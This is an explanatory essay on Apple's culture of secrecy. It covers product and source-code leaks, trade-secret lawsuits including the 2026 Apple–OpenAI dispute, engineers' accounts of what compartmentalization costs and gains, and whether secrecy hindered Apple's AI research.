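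Apple had tried persuasion first. In mid-2017, its security staff gave employees a presentation on how to avoid leaks. One speaker, Jenny Hubbert, said that a successful surprise was part of Apple's brand and called a leak "a direct hit to all of us". David Rice, the director of global security, advised employees to use a "built-in relationship monitor" to avoid letting something slip to friends. Somebody recorded the presentation and gave it to The Outline. The 2018 memo reached reporters too. Apple had to give these warnings to many employees, and a single employee who wasn't persuaded could leak them.

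Product leaks also continued. Fortune reported that between the 2017 presentation and the memo, news organisations published details of the iPhone X, a new Apple Watch, new iPads, and an augmented-reality headset still in development. Seth Weintraub, who founded 9to5Mac, said he almost had to go back to the original iPhone to find an Apple announcement that had really astonished him. His site publishes leaks, so he had reason to play down Apple's success at keeping secrets, but the list of leaked products is long enough to support him.

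Apple reported better results in factories, saying in the memo that its work with suppliers had "nearly eliminated" thefts of prototypes and products. The claim is plausible, though Apple published no figures with it. A factory can count the phone casings it makes and search people at the gate, but those checks can't stop an engineer from describing a feature to a reporter from memory.

The cost of the leaks to Apple is disputed. In May 2017, Tim Cook blamed weak iPhone sales partly on more frequent reports about future models. The Outline objected that Apple had released a new iPhone every autumn since 2011, so customers who wanted the next one would have waited anyway. That is a fair point for ordinary years, but customers may wait longer if they have read that the next phone will look completely different, as the iPhone X did. Apple has not published sales data that would separate the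 effect of leaks from that of its regular release schedule.

### The iBoot source code

In February 2018, source code from iBoot appeared on GitHub. iBoot is the program that starts the iPhone and checks that the operating system is genuine before loading it. MacRumors' *iPhone Source Code Was Leaked by Low-Level Apple Employee* summarises an investigation by the news site Motherboard, which spoke to people involved and examined screenshots and text messages.

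A junior employee had taken the code in 2016, encouraged by friends who worked on jailbreaking, which means removing Apple's limits on what an iPhone can run. He had no grudge against the company. He shared the code with a group of five people who did not intend to publish it, but a copy got out, circulated more widely in 2017 and eventually became public. Apple had it removed from GitHub within days, but by then it had been outside the company for about two years.

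One friend told Motherboard, "He pulled everything, all sorts of Apple internal tools and whatnot." The friend probably did not mean "everything" literally, but the reporters saw screenshots of other source code and file names that were not in the public leak. One junior person could therefore reach both the start-up code of Apple's most important product and some internal tools.

This fits badly with the intern's account of having clearance for only one or two codebases. One possible explanation is that the employee needed iBoot and the tools for his job, so the need-to-know rule allowed him access. Another is that Apple guarded the code of phones already on sale less closely than its plans for new ones. The case shows that low-ranking employees did not always have narrow access. But MacRumors does not say what the employee worked on, so we can't tell from this case how finely Apple divides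 its code.

Apple confirmed that the code was genuine, but said that it was three years old and that the security of its products did not depend on keeping source code secret. MacRumors agreed that ordinary users had little to fear, but noted that the leak could help people find weaknesses to use in new jailbreaks. These positions are compatible, because a well-designed system should stay secure even when attackers have its source code, though the code helps them look for flaws.

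### Three engineers on the car project

The best-documented thefts are from the car project, because prosecutors criminally charged three of its engineers. Xiaolang Zhang, whose database activity jumped in April 2018, pleaded guilty in August 2022 to one count of stealing trade secrets. In February 2024, a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). He also received three years of supervised release and had to pay Apple $146,984, NDTV reported.

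Zhang had been preparing to join a Chinese electric car startup. Prosecutors accused him of copying a 25-page document that included drawings of a circuit board for part of a self-driving vehicle. A circuit board design can take months of work, and a competitor who studied it could avoid repeating the failed attempts that came before.

In January 2019, prosecutors charged Jizhong Chen, another of the project's core employees. They alleged that he had offered Apple's information to a Chinese competitor, hoping to get a job there. Lashinsky (2019) pointed out that the agent who wrote the complaint did not speculate about whether a company or a government had sent Chen to Apple. The third engineer, Weibao Wang, had left for China by the time the US Department of Justice announced his indictment in 2023. Zhang admitted his offence, but the charges against Chen and Wang are accusations.

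Apple's procedures worked as designed in Zhang's case. He had completed the usual steps and received access because his job required it. Under this process, Apple can check whether an engineer needs information but not whether the engineer will be looking for another job two years later.

The access records were more useful. They helped investigators reconstruct Zhang's last days at the company, and the FBI charged him within about ten weeks of his resignation. But the court sentenced him more than five years after the charge. Dismissal would be a more immediate threat than prison to an engineer considering whether to take a file, but someone who has already decided to leave has little reason to fear dismissal.

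### Suits against former employees

Apple also sues people itself, and some of these suits suggest that need-to-know access can be very broad. MacRumors (2024) reported that Apple had sued Andrew Aude, an engineer who worked on battery performance, accusing him of leaking to journalists. Apple said his job had given him knowledge of dozens of its most sensitive projects. Nearly every Apple device has a battery, so an engineer who specialises in batteries may need to know about nearly every device, and a need-to-know rule would then do little to limit what he learns.

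Seniority can have a similar effect. Apple sued Simon Lancaster, who had worked there for over a decade, alleging that he used his position to get into meetings and see documents about unreleased hardware, then passed secrets to a reporter (Fox Business, *Apple sues former employee over leaking trade secrets to reporter*). If Apple is right, colleagues may have been reluctant to ask a senior person why he needed to be in those meetings.

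In 2025, Apple sued two former employees who had left for other companies. *Apple is suing a former senior employee, alleging he stole trade secrets* (Smith, 2025) describes the case against Di Liu, a senior product design engineer on the Vision Pro headset who went to Snapchat's maker, Snap. Apple accused him of taking thousands of documents shortly before he left. Apple also sued Chen Shi, who had worked on sensors for the Apple Watch, along with the Chinese phone maker Oppo and a Californian company, Innopeak. It alleged that the two companies had hired Shi to obtain its secrets, according to PhoneArena's *Apple sues former employee for allegedly handing trade secrets to Oppo*. The complaints give only Apple's side and don't prove its allegations.

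Both engineers allegedly took material about the kind of product they had been working on, which a new employer in the same business would want. Thousands of documents is a lot for one person to have under a system meant to give each person only what they need, although a senior designer on a complicated headset may have needed that many.

### The dispute with OpenAI

Apple filed its largest case in July 2026 against OpenAI, which is developing its own consumer devices. Apple is also suing io Products, a hardware company that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees. One of them, Tang Tan, is OpenAI's chief hardware officer. He spent about 24 years at Apple and became the vice president in charge of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Apple accuses him of using job interviews to get secrets from its employees (Herrera, 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design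 star Jony Ive's io Products firm*). OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

The other defendant is Chang Liu, the engineer whose former colleagues asked him for help finding files. Apple alleges that he kept downloading confidential hardware files after joining OpenAI, and that an Apple employee helped him. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint quotes a message in which Liu told that employee that he could still get in and that it was "so funny". If the allegation is true, Apple's controls failed where they should have been simplest to apply, since someone who has left the company no longer needs access to any of its confidential information.

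More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and each of them knows things that would be useful there. Hiring them is mostly legal. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that California allows a company to hire hundreds of a competitor's employees (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). Taking and using confidential documents would not be legal. An engineer may use the skill gained from ten years of designing phones, but not a former employer's drawings. It is much harder for a court to classify what an engineer simply remembers, such as which supplier can hold a difficult tolerance or which design failed its tests.

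Compartmentalization should help here, because people cannot take information they never learned. But it restricts senior managers least. Someone who oversees the iPhone's design has to know how its parts fit together and what is planned for later years, and rivals would most like to hire people with that knowledge.

The court has not decided whether anybody stole anything. At a hearing on 14 October 2026, Judge Edward Davila, who had also sentenced Zhang, said he was "highly likely" to bar the former employees from using Apple's information, but he thought Apple was asking too much by proposing to inspect every device that held its secrets. Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only "a few" bad apples, not 400, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The lawyer was trying to make the request sound modest, but he also conceded,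 unusually, that nearly all of the people who left for OpenAI had taken nothing Apple wanted to pursue.

Two days later, the judge approved an agreement between the parties. The defendants promised not to use or disclose Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that contained it. This made a ruling on Apple's request for an injunction unnecessary (The Dispute Index, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*). The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027 (Mendes, 2026, *Apple and OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit now has an official trial date*). In June 2026, a California judge dismissed a similar suit before trial, in which Elon Musk's company xAI had accused OpenAI of recruiting an engineer for his knowledge of xAI's chatbot.

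On 27 November, OpenAI countersued Apple, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI said an employee had left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months, learned about a new device and plans for later ones, and then returned to Apple. In an earlier filing, it said the employee had taken more than a hundred highly confidential files and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple denies using the employee to obtain OpenAI's information and called the claims "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own suit (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026).

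### Files left in personal accounts

More than half a dozen former Apple employees told The Information that they had unintentionally kept confidential company information after they left, because Apple mixed personal and work iCloud accounts. An iPhone can be signed in to only one main account at a time, so using a separate work account would have meant carrying a second phone, which most people didn't bother to do.

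Apple has a work folder in iCloud that it removes when an employee leaves. But many internal documents are not saved there automatically, so files shared by colleagues stayed mixed in with employees' own. Some former employees even received notifications when someone at Apple updated a document, including plans for product launches, according to MacRumors' *Apple's iCloud File Sharing Left Ex-Employees With Access to Secret Documents* (2026). This is worse than keeping an old copy, because former employees could keep learning new secrets. Some were afraid to delete the files in case doing so attracted Apple's attention.

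The problem seen in 2026 dated back to at least 2021, when employees complained to reporters that document owners often forgot to put files in the work folder. Apple covers prototypes with black cloth, yet it was leaving launch plans on the phones of people who worked elsewhere. It seems to have tolerated this known gap for years, perhaps because closing it would have made work less convenient.

Apple said it does not pursue legal claims against former employees who accidentally keep documents in their personal iCloud accounts. But before the OpenAI suit, its lawyers had told some of them in stern letters that they held confidential material, The Information reported. In an earlier dispute with the chip startup Rivos, Apple had also pursued an employee who kept work files in personal iCloud storage. Apple could reply that he kept them on purpose, but other former employees would have difficulty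 proving that they kept theirs by accident.

Rivos accused Apple of letting employees leave with files, "whether by neglect" or to create a pretext for suing them and their new employers. The two companies settled, so no court ruled on the accusation. Neglect is the simpler explanation, since deliberately leaving confidential files with hundreds of people would put Apple's secrets at risk for the sake of an occasional lawsuit.

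The iCloud policy could also weaken Apple's claim in court that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Mendes noted that Apple's complaint against OpenAI lists regular training, signed agreements, the return of company devices and exit interviews among those measures. OpenAI has argued that Apple fails to manage access properly when people leave. Apple told the court that the downloads at the centre of its case came from another company's cloud storage service, not iCloud, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple lawsuit against OpenAI says iCloud mess didn't play a role*. So even if the iCloud files were an accident, that would not explain those downloads.

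### Investigators, dismissals and legal objections

Apple's Global Security team tries to prevent leaks, and its Worldwide Investigations team looks into them afterwards. Some members of these teams came from American intelligence agencies and the Department of Justice, according to The Outline. Apple usually fires the leakers it identifies. The 2018 memo added that leakers may struggle to find another job, and in serious cases Apple sues or goes to the police.

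Investigators can find out what a suspect had access to more easily than what he told other people. When investigators interviewed Aude in November 2023, he denied any leaks, and Apple alleges that he deleted evidence from his work phone during the interview. A month later, he admitted to some disclosures. Apple said it sued him partly because it could not know everything he had disclosed, or to whom.

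One objection to this enforcement comes from labour law. American employees have a right to discuss their pay and conditions, and a broad definition of confidential information can deter them from exercising that right. Chris Baker, a lawyer who represented a Google employee fired over a leak, told Bloomberg that such definitions at technology companies in general make people say nothing, "even about issues they're allowed to talk about". Apple gave up one such definition in its 2025 settlement with the labour board.

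Other objections concern employees' freedom to leave. Gerard Williams, a former Apple employee who founded the processor company Nuvia, said that Apple had sued him to intimidate others who were thinking of leaving. Apple's suit drew on extensive records of his calls and text messages. The court rejected Williams's claim, but Apple dropped its own case in 2023, MacRumors reported. OpenAI now argues more broadly that Apple has created a situation in which it can accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple responds that the case concerns people who deliberately took information about unreleased products.

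Privacy is the third source of complaint. Apple's employment agreement gives the company wide rights to search, including bags and locked desks on its premises, and employees can expect no privacy on personal devices they use for Apple's business. Employees who resign must return their work computers without wiping them, even if the computers contain private messages or tax records. OpenAI also alleges that Apple monitored Liu's personal messages after he had left, and that it still has access to other former employees' devices and accounts. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

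When employees use the same accounts for work and personal life, Apple's documents end up with former employees and employees' private messages end up with Apple. Separate work accounts would reduce both problems. They would also deprive Apple of some of the evidence it uses to catch people, although nothing shows that this is why it has kept the shared accounts.

### What the restrictions can prevent

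Zhang's offence and most of the takings that Apple and prosecutors have alleged involved people who had authorized access to the secrets. Compartmentalization could not have stopped them from taking something, only limited what they could reach. The car cases are consistent with this, since all three engineers faced charges over material from the car project and none over the iPhone.

That limit may matter less than it seems. An engineer leaving for an electric car company wants files about cars, and probably would not take the iPhone's keyboard software even if the codebase were open. Rivals recruit people who have worked on what they want to build, and those people already have access to the relevant files. The restrictions do more against an outsider who gets into one employee's account, or against someone who takes whatever is available, such as the employee behind the iBoot leak, though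 that employee could still access a good deal.

Product news is harder to contain because a leaker needs only one fact, and thousands of people may know it. Apple has still kept some large secrets. Swift surprised most of the company's own software engineers after nearly four years of development, and few people had seen the first iPhone's interface before its launch. In both cases, only a small group knew for most of the development period. The 2018 leak of the software plans, by contrast, came from a meeting of hundreds of people.

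The leaks that the restrictions prevented can't be counted, because nobody can know whether an engineer would have leaked a project they never learned about. Comparing Apple's record with Google's wouldn't solve this, because the two companies have different secrets and attract different amounts of attention from reporters. A picture of the next iPhone can bring a website much more traffic than news of a change to Google's payment code.

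## What engineers say the restrictions cost and what they gain

The evidence on how the restrictions affect Apple's engineers comes from former employees describing their own experiences. Their accounts conflict, partly because they did different jobs, and some who describe drawbacks say the restrictions were still worth it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much time engineers lose because they can't talk to colleagues, or save because colleagues can't interrupt them.

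### Help from experts outside the project

Other people at Apple seemed qualified to help Ken Kocienda with the first iPhone's touchscreen keyboard. The keys had to be smaller than a fingertip, so users could not see which one they were hitting, and they could not feel the edges of the keys on the glass. The problem became so serious that in the autumn of 2005, Henri Lamiraux called the software engineers, about two dozen people at most, out of their offices and told them all to drop their other work and build keyboards, according to the podcast interview *Inside Apple Software Design* (Chen and Kocienda, 2019).

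Kocienda's solution was autocorrection. He assumed that people knew how to spell a word and had aimed for the right keys but missed a few, so his software looked for neighbouring letters that fitted better. It never added or removed letters, so five taps always produced five letters.

Apple already employed specialists in related problems. Some had written software that turns keystrokes into Japanese text, which also requires working out what a typist means. Apple's engineers had also used a statistical technique called latent semantic mapping to recognise junk mail. Kocienda wanted to talk to these people, but Apple had not told them about the iPhone. Jobs was still approving each new person himself, and Kocienda recalled that there was no real process for adding the specialists. Lamiraux and then Forstall let him ask questions as long as he did not explain why. The specialists guessed that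 he was working on something secret and told him about their work.

Kocienda told the Computer History Museum that these conversations helped orient him in an unfamiliar subject. But when the interviewer asked how significant the specialists' experience with Asian languages had been, he said it "wasn't at all". In the podcast, he said he got conceptual help but nothing concrete to put into the software, because correcting missed keys turned out to need different methods from writing Japanese.

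Kocienda could not collaborate with the specialists, who could not try his prototype or see the words it got wrong and could answer only the questions he thought to ask. He acknowledged that it would have been different if he could "really enlist their help", although he thought that would have changed how his small team worked. He is probably right that the two problems differed. It is harder to say whether the specialists would have found a better or faster solution, since they never saw the problem.

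The delay seems to have done Apple little harm in this case. The first iPhone supported only English, and after the launch the same specialists took over Japanese and Chinese typing. A smaller consequence of the restrictions was that Kocienda's dictionary did not contain the word "iPhone". He learned the name at the launch and had to add it the next day.

Apple had a more direct need for Terry Lambert. PhoneArena's *Ex-Apple engineer talks about working on the original iPhone* credits him with about 6% of the code in the Mac's kernel, which Apple was adapting for the phone. Yet at first he was on the project only because colleagues had let him in informally. So how much the rule hindered the work depended partly on how willing people were to break it.

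### A team that had what it needed

Kocienda and Richard Williamson both said secrecy hardly hindered them. Williamson told the Computer History Museum that he also socialised with his colleagues on the project, so he rarely had to watch what he said. Kocienda called the team "self-sufficient in a way", with enough people and different skills to finish the job. The only exception he remembered was the conversations with the text-entry specialists.

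There was very little secrecy inside the team, which never had more than about 20 software engineers and 10 designers by Kocienda's count. An engineer with a new idea would build a demonstration and hand it to anyone whose door was open. When nobody knew how large an icon should be, the engineer Scott Herz wrote a game in which players tapped rectangles of random sizes as fast as they could. His colleagues played it, and the game recorded their misses. Almost everyone could hit a square 57 pixels wide, so he made the icons that size, and the first iPhone shipped with them.

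Herz needed only a few willing players, and they all worked near him. The game would have been harder to run if he had needed a hundred players, or people who had never seen the phone.

The two men also worked in the part of the project where secrecy caused the least trouble, because they and nearly everyone they dealt with knew about the interface. Andy Grignon and Nitin Ganatra had to work with engineers who were not allowed to see it, and used a curtain and whiteboard sketches to get around the restriction. An engineer's opinion of the secrecy may depend mostly on how often the job required talking to people with different access.

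### The first AirPods

The teams that developed the first AirPods, Apple's wireless earphones, seem to have needed each other more than they realised. In Fast Company Middle East's *How Apple overcame its culture of secrecy to create AirPods Pro*, Chris Deaver, a human resources partner at Apple, said the teams worked apart for months and came together only shortly before the launch, when they spent five or six hours a day in meetings. He said people were frustrated and exhausted, and some wanted to leave or never work with a particular colleague again.

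Deaver gave no technical examples, but a hypothetical one shows why meeting late creates extra work. Suppose one team plans for a larger battery than another team has left room for. If they compare drawings in the second month, one of them only has to change a drawing, but if they first compare finished parts in the last month, somebody has to redesign a part that other teams have already built around. The meetings also take time. A five-hour meeting of ten people uses 50 hours of work, more than one of them would normally do in a week.

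Deaver and a few human resources colleagues looked for teams at Apple that worked together well. They found one in the camera group, which held a weekly meeting called the Camera Braintrust, modelled on a practice at the animation studio Pixar. Leaders from different teams described their progress, their problems and what they needed from the others. Apple held similar regular meetings for the AirPods Pro, a later version with noise cancelling, and Deaver's group coached some of the leaders and engineers. He wrote that the teams became more open and worked together better, and that Apple then extended the approach to all of its research and development.

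This did not end the need-to-know rule. Deaver concluded that employees could share more while still keeping secrets. He did not say whether Apple admitted more people to the project or only got people already admitted to talk earlier and more often. If it was the latter, the company removed much of the harm from the restrictions without making a leak more likely, since nobody learned of a project they had not known about.

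Deaver also found that people kept quiet about things they could have shared. New engineers asked him how they should know whom they could tell, and said they did not want to end up fired or in jail. The successful leaders he interviewed shared much more than new employees realised. A frightened engineer who can't tell what the rule allows will probably share too little. Apple could reduce this excess secrecy by explaining the rule better.

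Deaver's account calls for some caution. He worked at Apple from 2015 to 2019, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple's secrecy created engineer burnout, led to a Different Together collaborative approach*, but not as an engineer. Managers often called him in when teams were already fighting about information, so he saw more of the failures than of the teams that got along. He credits a programme he helped create, and he now runs BraveCore, a consultancy on company culture. He gave no figures for delays, resignations or faults. Apple had also already learned how to make wireless earphones before the AirPods Pro, so the work might have gone more smoothly even without the meetings.

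9to5Mac also pointed out that Deaver never explained why the camera teams could work so openly. Perhaps a camera involves so many kinds of specialist that working separately had already failed there, but that is a guess.

MacDailyNews' *How Apple learned how to share in order to create AirPods Pro* (2022) answered Deaver by quoting Steve Jobs, who had called Apple "an incredibly collaborative company". Jobs may well have seen it that way because he and a few other executives knew about all the projects and could talk to anyone working on them.

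### Duplicated work

Teams that cannot see each other's work may duplicate it. David Black, who spent nearly 12 years at Apple, said in Business Insider's *Here's Why Secrecy Is So Important At Apple* that someone in one group would be hiring a designer for a product's packaging while someone in another group was trying to do the same. He said the groups were all "kind of competing to do the same thing".

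Black nevertheless thought that secrecy helped the company run smoothly. Managers sent requests through one central group rather than settling such matters among themselves, and senior leaders watched for projects that were about to conflict. Black saw it as a useful check that an employee could not simply ask the marketing team for something, because marketing might have contrary instructions from above.

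Another advantage he mentioned was that Apple could cancel a project without disappointing many people, because few had heard of it. A company that announces its plans to all its staff may find it harder to cancel a project, since other teams will have begun to rely on it. This is one of the better arguments for internal secrecy, because it applies even if nobody leaks anything.

Black's defence depends heavily on top executives, who he said needed "incredible insight" into the organisations below them to prevent collisions. That was at least feasible under Jobs. Chen and Kocienda discussed how few products Apple made when Kocienda arrived in 2001, and Kocienda thought this was why Jobs could follow each software team's progress himself. When a company has many more products, its executives can check a smaller share of the work, and the engineers who might notice a duplicate still can't see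 what other teams are doing.

Black worked in consulting and education marketing, so his example concerns packaging and is weaker evidence about duplicated code. Some of Apple's duplication was also deliberate, as when it ran two competing phone projects. Running competing projects can be a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, and it would cost an open company just as much.

### Missing explanations

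New employees at Apple had to find out a lot for themselves. Lashinsky reported that nobody helped them connect their computers to the network on their first day, because Apple assumed that anyone good enough to be hired could manage it. Each newcomer got the name of an "iBuddy", a colleague from another team who would answer questions, but many met theirs only once or twice before they became too busy. An observer of the company thought this was clever because it forced people to meet each other.

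Asking for help probably works better for connecting a computer to a network than for understanding another team's software. Someone with a network problem knows what to ask, and the person who can answer is free to do so. The anonymous intern who described working on one or two codebases had neither advantage and often had to wait for a busy teammate.

Secrecy need not lead to poor documentation, though. The Swift team included technical writers in its design meetings and had a book explaining the language ready on the day it was announced. In *Chris Lattner on the origins of Swift*, Lattner credited much of the language's rapid adoption to that work. He also said that having to explain a feature while designing it improved the design, because an awkward explanation often revealed a fault. Apple had an unusual reason to write everything down, since it was about to hand the language to outside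 developers. An internal tool with 50 users may never get a technical writer, and Google's experience suggests that open code doesn't guarantee documentation either.

### Strain

Several people told Lashinsky that keeping secrets was stressful. One remembered Jobs warning employees during company broadcasts that anyone who disclosed what they heard would be fired and prosecuted. "I'd have nightmares," this person said. After friends were reprimanded for talking too much, a former engineer concluded that it was best not to discuss work at all.

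Lashinsky cited the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who has written that keeping secrets is unhealthy for the brain. In Lashinsky's view, Apple avoids this by telling employees as little as possible. People who know nothing about the next iPhone don't have to hide it from their friends. But they may still worry about whether something they do know is secret, like the new engineers who went to Deaver.

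This strain is hard to separate from the effects of long hours. Williamson had three children while working on the iPhone and missed much of their early years, which he regretted only later. He blamed the hours rather than the secrecy, and still called the project one of the best times of his life.

His team also fought, although its members were free to talk to one another. During one meeting, Kim Vorath, who ran scheduling and testing, got into a shouting match with another manager over something Williamson could no longer remember. She went to her office and slammed the door so hard that it jammed, and Forstall had to break the lock with a baseball bat. Williamson blamed exhaustion and an approaching deadline. The same pressures may explain some of the conflict over the first AirPods that Deaver attributed to secrecy.

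### Why Chris Lattner left

The best-known claim that secrecy drove an engineer away from Apple concerns Chris Lattner, the creator of Swift. Lattner, then senior director of the developer tools department, announced on 10 January 2017 that he was leaving, as Vanian (2017) reported in *Apple Open Source Programming Guru To Leave Company*. He was going to Tesla to take charge of the software for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

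Business Insider's *How Apple's culture of secrecy 'wears down' its top developers* quoted an anonymous person from Lattner's circle of developer friends, who said Lattner had always felt constrained in what he could discuss publicly and how he could recruit, and that such limits could "really wear people down". The article itself gave other reasons for his departure. Swift now had a large community to look after it, and developer tools were a side business for Apple, while self-driving technology was central to Tesla.

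Lattner denied the claim. MacRumors' *Tesla-Bound Chris Lattner May Have 'Felt Constrained' by Apple's Culture of Secrecy* (2017) was updated with his response on Twitter that the decision had "nothing to do with 'openness'" and that the supposed friend was "either fabricated or speculating". He later told MacRumors, in a statement reproduced by the blog 512 Pixels, that he could have seen himself staying at Apple for many more years, but that the chance to enter a new field with the Autopilot team was "irresistible". At a public discussion that June, he said the Swift team was strong enough not to need him and that it was time to move on, according to *Chris Lattner on the Realm WWDC 2017 Swift panel* (2017).

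In Accidental Tech Podcast's *Chris Lattner Interview Transcript* (2017), one of the hosts told Lattner that people rarely criticise an employer they have just left, but that the straightforward, boring explanation was probably right anyway. Lattner said that sounded about right. He may therefore have issued his denial out of politeness, but he could have been polite without suggesting that the friend was made up or only guessing. Business Insider also wrote that he had started at Apple five years earlier, when he had joined in 2005, which casts doubt on how well its source knew him. Lattner's denial under his own name is better evidence than an anonymous account of his feelings.

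Lattner did think secrecy had drawbacks, though that doesn't mean he left Apple because of it. He described how colleagues had misunderstood his team's priorities while Swift was hidden from them. At the June discussion, he said that before Swift became open source, the team didn't have many people debating its design, and that "you really need that to make something great".

Even if the friend was right, the complaint was about talking to the public and recruiting, not about what Apple's engineers may tell each other. Two other examples in the Business Insider article also concern communication with outsiders. According to the article, Apple's entire networking team quit within a week in 2015 after the company refused to let them collaborate with outside engineers through the Open Compute Project, an industry group led by Facebook. The article also mentions AI researchers who wanted to publish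 their work. Apple could have relaxed its restrictions on outside communication without relaxing its internal ones, or the reverse.

Departures are a poor measure of the restrictions' downsides. Kocienda stayed for more than 15 years and Black for nearly 12, and people who can't stand secrecy probably leave sooner or never apply. A few famous exits are weak evidence without resignation rates for comparable teams under different rules.

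### Focus and office politics

The main argument that internal secrecy makes people more productive comes from Lashinsky. In his talk at Stanford, he contrasted the cafeterias at Google and Apple. Google has often said it offers free food so that employees will sit together, talk about their work and perhaps learn something by chance. At Apple, people pay for lunch and do not discuss what they are working on. Lashinsky compared Apple employees to horses in blinders, which look straight ahead and charge forward.

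The argument is plausible because attention is limited. An engineer who can read about every project may spend an afternoon commenting on one unrelated to their own work. Steve Doil, a former executive in Apple's supply-chain organisation, told Lashinsky that even a slightly distracted person slowed down the team.

Lattner's experience offers some support. When Apple opened Swift's development to the public, his team received hundreds of emails a day on one mailing list. He told the Accidental Tech Podcast that dealing with the community took time away from programming and was partly why a planned technical goal was delayed. Opening a project to a few thousand colleagues would be less of a burden than opening it to the whole world. Lattner also considered the opening of Swift a great success despite the delay.

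However, a team can let colleagues read its code without having to answer their questions, and it can ignore their suggestions until a suitable time. Some of the focus that Lashinsky describes could come from fewer meetings and clear priorities, which do not require secrecy.

The claim that secrecy limits office politics is weaker. Lashinsky argues that employees below a certain rank know too little to play politics. But Deaver listed hoarded information, personal agendas and infighting among the effects of secrecy, and hoarding information is itself political because it gives a team power over colleagues who need what it knows. The two men may be describing different ranks, since ordinary engineers can have little to fight over even when the leaders who control access to information fight a lot.

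Former insiders told Lashinsky that Apple's cooperation came from its command-and-control structure. Kocienda also remembered little politics, but he credited Apple's practice of naming a "directly responsible individual" for each part of the product, so that everybody knew who would make the decision. He and the designer Bas Ording collaborated so closely on the keyboard that when patent lawyers asked which of them had invented something, neither could say. Members of their team showed each other nearly everything, so they didn't need secrecy to get along, although it may have helped by keeping the rest of the company away.

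### When the restrictions cost most

Apple's successful products don't show whether the restrictions were worthwhile. The iPhone succeeded after a development that Kocienda enjoyed, and the first AirPods sold in the millions after one that Deaver describes as miserable. Apple also had talented engineers, plenty of money and an unusually demanding chief executive, any of which could have made up for delays caused by secrecy. The complaints may also overstate the harm, because a daily six-hour meeting is memorable and nobody has shown how much of it an open company would have avoided.

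The accounts are easier to reconcile when we consider the circumstances, and team size seems to matter a great deal. When Chen and Kocienda discussed whether secrecy was a feature or a bug, Kocienda answered "Yes". He valued being able to invite everybody to a meeting or gather the whole team in the hallway within 30 seconds. He thought a larger team might have finished more features, but perhaps not to the same standard. The first two major versions of the iPhone's software lacked copy and paste because the team had no time to build it.

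Those benefits come mostly from being small, and a small team doesn't have to be secret. Apple could have kept 20 software engineers on the iPhone and shown their work to 200 others. Secrecy makes it easier to keep a team small, because a manager can refuse outsiders without offending them. But a company can also keep teams small by limiting how many people it assigns.

A weakness of small teams is that only one person may know a project well. In MacRumors' *Apple's Flexible Engineering Teams Said to Operate Like a Startup* (2010), the former Apple engineer Sachin Agarwal said the company had not updated its Remote app for the iPad or the iPhone 4's sharper screen because the only engineer who had written it was busy with something else. Agarwal admired the system, in which engineers moved to whatever was most urgent. Moving engineers also spreads knowledge between projects without opening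 the code to everyone, though slowly.

The team's range of skills also matters. The iPhone's software team had most of the skills it needed, and Kocienda gained little the one time he tried to borrow more. He still thought a small closed group might lack the talent for a hard problem and might not resemble the people it was designing for. A team cannot always tell when it lacks a skill. Lattner's group learned how much Swift lacked only after admitting more language experts.

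How much a team depends on others is probably the most important factor. Kocienda could write and test most of his keyboard alone. The AirPods teams had to make their parts work together, so any decision one team made in private could cause trouble for another. The same rule was a minor inconvenience for Kocienda but, if Deaver is right, caused months of avoidable work for the AirPods teams. This would also explain why Deaver thought the problem had grown. Apple had relied on small groups of engineers who had known each other for years, but by 2015 it had many more people in more places, working on products that depended on each other.

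Nearly all of this testimony is also older than the AI tools engineers now use. Pike, in *The Rise of Transparency*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make a company's internal information more useful to its employees, because software can search and interpret far more of it than a person could read. If so, a closed repository hinders an engineer more than it did in 2005, when the realistic alternative was to ask a colleague. Pike's evidence is anecdotal, and in some of the anecdotes AI search tools showed employees salary data that nobody had meant them to see.

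## Whether secrecy held back Apple's AI work

Apple's AI work is the closest test of how its secrecy affects research rather than products. A team designing a phone knows roughly what it wants to make and can build a prototype to see whether it works. AI researchers often can't tell in advance which method will succeed, so they have more to gain from hearing what others have tried, including what failed.

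Apple also had a head start. It bought Siri, its voice assistant, from a startup in 2010 and put it on the iPhone a year later, but by 2026 Apple needed Google's help to rebuild it. Since 2015, critics have blamed secrecy for at least part of that decline. The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate, though, because Apple's AI groups had several other problems at the same time.

### The criticism in 2015

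In October 2015, Jack Clark of *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Apple was largely absent from the exchange of results that AI research depends on (quoted at length in MacDailyNews' *Apple’s extreme secrecy retarding its artificial intelligence work*, 2015). Google, Microsoft and IBM had all presented papers at one of the field's main conferences the year before. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer at the University of Montreal, said Apple's researchers attended but named their employer only if asked. He thought a company could not benefit from the research community just by watching it, and said of Apple, "I believe if they don't change their attitude, they will stay behind."

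Apple had not published any AI papers. Its AI staff had to lock their offices when they left, and the company did not tell them what similar teams at Apple were doing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*. This last restriction could slow research. Suppose the Siri team and the keyboard team both train software to guess a user's next word, and one of them finds that cleaning the training data in a certain way halves the errors. If the other team never hears of it, it may spend months making the same discovery.

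The academics Clark interviewed talked more about recruitment. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* reports that Graham Taylor, a machine learning professor at the University of Guelph, said Apple did not even let new AI staff announce their jobs on LinkedIn or Twitter. *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (pbokelly, 2015) includes remarks by Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine learning centre at Berkeley, that top students choosing a job cared most about being able to keep publishing. It also quotes Sergey Levine, who complained that it is "very hard to do science like that". Levine worked at Google, which was competing for the same students.

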